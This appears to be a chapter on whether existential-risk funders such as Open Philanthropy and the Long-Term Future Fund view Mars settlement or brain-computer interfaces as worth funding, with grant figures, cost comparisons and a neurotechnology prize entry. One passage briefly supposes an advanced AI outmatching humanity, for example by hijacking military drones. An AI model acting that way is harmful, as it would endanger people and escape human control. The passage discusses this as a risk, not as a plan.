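Gottlieb's assemblies would advise governments, but a few private funders already try to spend money on behalf of future generations. The best known is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy when it made the grants and ran the prize discussed below. It investigates causes and recommends grants for funders to make. Most of its recommendations go to Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

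No existential-risk funder appears to have published a formal assessment of Neuralink or SpaceX as protection against existential risk. Two people who worked at Open Philanthropy gave their own opinions, one to a journalist and the other on a personal blog. The funders' criteria and grants provide some indirect evidence of how they view these projects.

### Two personal verdicts

In 2018 Nick Beckstead, who wrote the 2015 paper on refuges, studied threats to human survival as a programme officer at Open Philanthropy. He told the news site Vox that a space colony would be expensive, take a long time and give poor protection against many risks. He saw "options that are an easier route to success", as Piper reports in *The case against Jeff Bezos's and Elon Musk's Mars colonies to save humanity* (2018).

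He liked the goal itself. In a version of the article titled *The case against colonizing space to save humanity* (2018), he says he would be "pretty excited" if somebody handed him a working Mars colony. He thought a self-sufficient colony could protect humanity from many of the dangers he had studied, but he expected it to take centuries. He would be much more optimistic if it were achievable within decades, as Musk believed.

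So Beckstead's verdict depends heavily on a forecast of how soon a settlement could become independent. The earlier example gave a settlement a one-in-ten chance of being independent by 2070, which reduced the risk from dangers other than AI by about 0.14 percentage points. Someone who expects the work to take centuries might put that chance at one in a hundred, and the benefit would fall to about 0.014 points. Beckstead gave his opinion before Starship had flown. The flights of 2026 are a reason to expect cheaper transport than he could have assumed, but they provide little evidence about how soon people could make chips or raise children on Mars, which may take longer than building the rockets.

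He also named advanced AI as a danger that a colony would not reduce. Piper asked Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI and is not a funder. Bensinger agreed, and thought a bunker in New Zealand would be just as useless. He said another planet might help if the danger were an AI that hijacked military drones, but he expected people to be outmatched more generally. Piper compared this to an amateur negotiating against a team of experienced corporate lawyers, who can be sure of losing without knowing which mistake will be decisive. Bensinger compared escaping to Mars to a plan to beat the chess computer Deep Blue, because it would work only as long as people were more resourceful than the machine.

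Luke Muehlhauser, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, gave his verdict on brain interfaces in *Musk's non-missing mood* (Muehlhauser, 2021), a blog post mainly about sincerity. He recalls talking to machine-learning researchers who put the chance of AI destroying civilisation within a few decades at 5%, 15% or even 40%, yet often did not seem upset or do anything in response. Musk did seem upset, and looked dejected when he described how little he had achieved by meeting President Obama, members of Congress and a gathering of state governors to warn them about AI.

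Muehlhauser believed that Musk had founded Neuralink to avert an AI catastrophe. He was "not optimistic" that brain interfaces could do so, for roughly the reasons Bostrom gave in *Superintelligence*, but he was glad Musk was trying.

A grantmaker can consistently hold both opinions. Muehlhauser loses nothing if Musk spends his own money on a long shot, but a grant would take money from something Muehlhauser considered more promising. His doubts add little to Bostrom's, because he gave no further argument.

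### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Funders of this kind usually judge a cause by three criteria. Importance is the amount of harm at stake, including how likely it is. Tractability is how much progress extra work would make. Neglectedness, which Open Philanthropy used to discuss as "crowdedness", is how little other people are already spending. Some donors combine the three in a formula:

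good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% increase in spending) × (% increase in spending per extra dollar)

Because of the last factor, private investment counts against a project. A gift of $1 million increases a $3 billion budget by about 0.03%, but a $10 million budget by 10%. The gift does more good for the project with the smaller budget unless the first two factors are 300 times as high for the other project.

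The formula works best where each increase in spending brings some benefit, but a settlement gives almost no long-term protection until it can survive alone. An early donation could therefore achieve nothing if nobody pays for the rest, or make the settlement independent sooner if somebody does.

Early in 2015, Open Philanthropy published its priorities among global catastrophic risks, which it had chosen using such criteria. It put preparation for pandemics and biological weapons first. Governments already spent heavily on this, but many useful improvements remained and few philanthropists were involved. The next group included AI, research on deliberately cooling the climate, and solar storms that might damage electricity grids. Here it looked for a substantial threat within the next century and useful work that could be done soon and that nobody else was funding. It had planned to be ready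 to spend $5 million to $30 million a year on each cause it chose.

Musk had just committed $10 million to research on AI risk, so Open Philanthropy was unsure how many good opportunities would remain for other donors. It still considered the subject highly important and decided to find out what his money would leave unfunded.

The post does not discuss space settlement or brain interfaces, but it expresses interest in measures that would help against several risks at once, such as making food supplies more secure and society more resilient. A refuge would qualify. A Mars colony would too, if it worked, but it would do poorly on the other tests, since it can't be ready soon and investors already pay for the rockets. Brain interfaces also do poorly on neglectedness, because Neuralink and Merge Labs have both raised hundreds of millions of dollars. They might do better on timing if alignment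 researchers needed only recordings from a few people.

### What the funders paid for

In 2018, Beckstead preferred to fund work on dangers on Earth, and Piper lists four projects that received grants. Scientists at Rutgers University were modelling how a nuclear war would change the climate, hoping that a clearer picture of the damage would lead to safer policies. Law researchers in Los Angeles were studying how countries might govern climate engineering. The Center for Global Development was drawing lessons about pandemics from the Ebola crisis, and researchers at Oxford were examining how countries could coordinate on AI. All four projects aimed to improve decisions before or during a catastrophe. None would help much if everyone on Earth died, which is the case a space settlement is meant for.

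Open Philanthropy has also supported research on the brain, though not as a way to reduce AI risk. In 2016 it gave an unrestricted $2.97 million to Edward Boyden's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, enough to support up to nine researchers for two years. Good Ventures describes the gift as part of an early exploration of science philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Massachusetts Institute of Technology Synthetic Neurobiology Group* (2018) announced another $3 million for expansion microscopy, a method that makes preserved tissue swell so that a microscope can resolve finer detail. The hope was to make mapping the connections between brain cells far cheaper. Such maps might eventually help engineers design better implants, but the stated reason for the funding was its value to brain research, so neither grant should be counted as support for Neuralink's approach.

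The Long-Term Future Fund made much smaller grants. Its payout report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists 327 grants worth $12.16 million over sixteen months, or about $37,000 each. A grant of that size can support a researcher for some months, but it can't pay for a clinical trial or a sealed habitat. The fund accepted 37% of all applications and half of those it did not reject immediately, which implies that it immediately rejected about a quarter. Fifty-two recipients asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants, which totaled $1.41 million, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what more than a tenth of the money supported.

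In 2026 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund decided to step back. They closed the fund instead of handing it to others because they thought donors had trusted them personally to choose the grants, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* directs donors to a new Transformative AI Fund. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* says the new fund will concentrate on technical AI safety and AI governance, and for now will support work on biological and nuclear risks only where they overlap with AI.

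Those rules would probably exclude a Mars settlement and most shelters. A brain-interface project could qualify if it had a convincing plan for making AI safer. Donors who want someone else to decide which catastrophic risks their money addresses also have fewer options now. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that Longview Philanthropy is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund as well.

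Other organisations have shown interest in less expensive ways. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes ambitious science and technology, hosted the talk in which Burns proposed using brain interfaces to supervise AI, though an invitation to speak is much weaker evidence of support than a grant. The project includes a study of whether such supervision would be economically feasible.

The lack of a grant is also weak evidence. Funders reject most proposals, sometimes because they lack staff who understand the field or because they think another donor would be a better fit. They also can't fund a good project if nobody applies.

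### A proposal to build the safer devices first

In 2022 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited the public to suggest new causes in entries of up to 5,000 words. It hoped the contest, the *Cause Exploration Prizes*, would turn up new areas to fund and people to work with. One entry proposed "differential neurotechnology development", building the most beneficial or risk-reducing devices before others. Wen (2024), in an overview of the field, attributes the entry to Cvitkovic and defines neurotechnology as anything that directly observes or affects the nervous system, which includes antidepressants and brain scanners as well as implants.

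The order of development matters because the same field could produce a treatment for depression, a better way to study human values, or a tool for controlling dissidents. Developing the beneficial inventions first can help even if nobody bans the harmful ones. For example, if devices that only read from the brain become good and cheap first, demand for devices that also write to it may be lower. Cvitkovic shared niplav's view that read-only devices would be safer.

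Besides collecting data on moral judgements, Cvitkovic suggested using brain-based lie detection to enforce agreements about AI. Companies that sell advanced chips could require buyers to prove that they intended not to build certain dangerous systems. Even a perfect test would have limits, since a buyer could change plans after passing it or resell the chips to someone who had not taken it. A device that reliably exposed such lies would also be similar to the one Rafferty fears.

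The proposal used past inventions to estimate how long new devices would take. Deep brain stimulation took about 40 years to go from the first human patients to regular use, including a pause of roughly 20 years before regulators were satisfied. Cochlear implants took about 50 years, and laser eye surgery took less than ten. Cvitkovic estimated an average of 30 years from the first demonstration in people to wide use, with a range of 10 to 50.

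Research on AI safety might not have to wait for wide use of brain-computer interfaces, because a few volunteers with excellent recordings could be enough. Cvitkovic estimated that this would take 10 to 20 years of concerted effort, which means 2032 to 2042 if counted from 2022 and if someone funds the work. Those dates are later than the AI Futures Project's forecasts but earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute panel's median of 2050.

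Some of the suggestions would each cost under $100,000 in the near term. One was to forecast which devices would arrive and when, and how well particular grants would work. Another was to start a patent pool, in which several owners license their inventions together. Large companies had sometimes bought smaller rivals' patents and left them unused, and a pool could make that harder. At the expensive end, three teams were ready to start research organisations that would each need tens of millions of dollars over about five years.

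Whether the field is neglected depends on how one defines it. Cvitkovic estimated that the world spent about $4 billion a year on developing neurotechnology for the brain and spinal cord, excluding drugs, and that almost none of it was meant to influence the order in which devices arrive. Neuralink seemed to be the only effort with that aim. Another million dollars is trivial next to $4 billion, but it could be a large increase in spending meant to change the order. The smaller total is the right comparison only if ordinary medical research would not have produced the safer devices first anyway. That condition seems more likely to hold for public standards and forecasts than for better electrodes, which companies already have strong reasons to develop.

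The neurotechnology proposal won $500 and was one of 20 honourable mentions among more than 150 submissions. Smith announced the results in *Cause Exploration Prizes*, and the top prize of $25,000 went to an entry on pesticides that damage the nervous system. The judges chose entries that engaged well with the questions and helped them understand the issues, but Smith warned that they had not checked every claim and did not necessarily endorse the arguments. The award suggests that the judges found the proposal worth reading, but it was not a decision about whether to fund the field.

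### Three billion dollars a year for Starship

SpaceX spent $3 billion on research and development for Starship in 2025 and another $930 million in the first three months of 2026, according to *The SpaceX IPO filing is filled with AI bets, Starship dreams*, a news report on its prospectus. The 2026 spending is equivalent to $3.7 billion a year.

| Spending | Period | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
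| Starship research and development | 2025 | $3 billion | *The SpaceX IPO filing is filled with AI bets, Starship dreams* |
| All grants by the Long-Term Future Fund | January 2022 to April 2023 | $12.16 million | Bergal and colleagues |
| Musk's commitment to research on AI risk | 2015 | $10 million | Open Philanthropy |
| Gifts to Boyden's laboratory | 2016 and 2018 | $5.97 million | Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy |
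| Prize for the neurotechnology proposal | 2022 | $500 | Smith |

At the 2025 rate, Starship development cost about $8.2 million a day, so the Long-Term Future Fund's grants over sixteen months would have covered a day and a half. The fund was only one donor, and not all its money went to AI safety, so its grants are a poor measure of funding for the whole field. Even if all philanthropic funding for AI safety totaled a hypothetical $300 million a year, it would be a tenth of the Starship budget.

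The comparison exaggerates how much SpaceX spends on protecting humanity. Starship is meant to launch satellites for Starlink, which already brings in about $11 billion a year. Investors who expect a profit would not have given their money to AI safety researchers. A fairer comparison would count only the money SpaceX spends because it wants to settle space, which nobody outside the company can measure. If that were 1% of the Starship budget, it would be $30 million, more than three times what the Long-Term Future Fund paid out in an average year.

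About 60% of SpaceX's capital spending in 2025 went to its AI division. If AI is the largest existential risk, the effect of that money on AI development could easily outweigh any benefit from a future space settlement.

A rough calculation shows why funders who think in terms of opportunity cost prefer other work. Transporting a million settlers might cost $4 trillion, the estimate used in the comparison with shelters. Suppose this bought a settlement that was certain to be independent by 2070 and had an even chance of surviving the loss of Earth. On the earlier figures, it would reduce this century's risk by about 1.35 percentage points. A $10 million gift would cover 1/400,000 of the cost, so its share of that reduction would be about 0.0000034 percentage points. If Ord's 10% estimate of AI risk is right, $10 million spent on AI safety would do as much good by reducing that risk by one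 three-millionth.

That is a very low bar, although nobody can prove that a particular gift clears it. A badly chosen gift could speed up dangerous AI. The calculation also divides the credit equally among all the dollars spent. If investors would pay for nearly all of a settlement anyway, a small gift for an essential part they had neglected could be worth far more than its share.

### The case that funders are too sceptical

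The known opinions come from a very small group. Beckstead and Muehlhauser worked for the same organisation, and their remarks are eight and five years old. Colleagues who read the same books can make the same mistake, and a few funders with similar criteria could then leave a good idea unfunded. This is a good reason to carry out a proper assessment, but only a slight reason to expect a favourable result, because critics with no connection to these funders have raised many of the same objections.

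The preference for work that is useful soon also puts slow projects at a permanent disadvantage. If a settlement takes a century, funders in 2015, 2035 and 2055 could each conclude that something else was more urgent, and nobody would start. Each might be right, because humanity has to survive near-term dangers to benefit from anything later. Waiting could also make settlement cheaper as rockets and robots improve. But some research, such as following children born on Mars into adulthood, takes decades no matter how rich or advanced the world becomes.

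Advocates have a better argument, which is that private money is unevenly distributed. Investors pay for rockets because satellites are profitable, and for implants because patients need them. They have much less reason to pay for the parts that would decide whether either project reduces existential risk. A donor could fund the mouse-breeding experiment in simulated Martian gravity, or a new sealed habitat on Earth. For brain interfaces, a modest grant could pay for security standards or for an experiment to test whether recordings improve a model's behaviour more than extra ratings would. Total spending on rockets and implants is therefore a poor measure of how neglected these questions are. A discouraging answer would also be useful, since it might stop people from relying on a protection that doesn't exist.

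Changes in AI funding could strengthen this argument. The managers of the Transformative AI Fund expect a lot of philanthropic money to arrive soon and think the field has too few organisations, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. If they are right, the next million dollars for AI safety may achieve less than the last million, and funding a small experiment elsewhere would have a lower opportunity cost. Pandemic prevention and food security would still compete for the money, and both could help long before a space settlement could. The case is therefore strongest for small studies that could change people's minds, and much weaker for helping to pay for rockets or implants.
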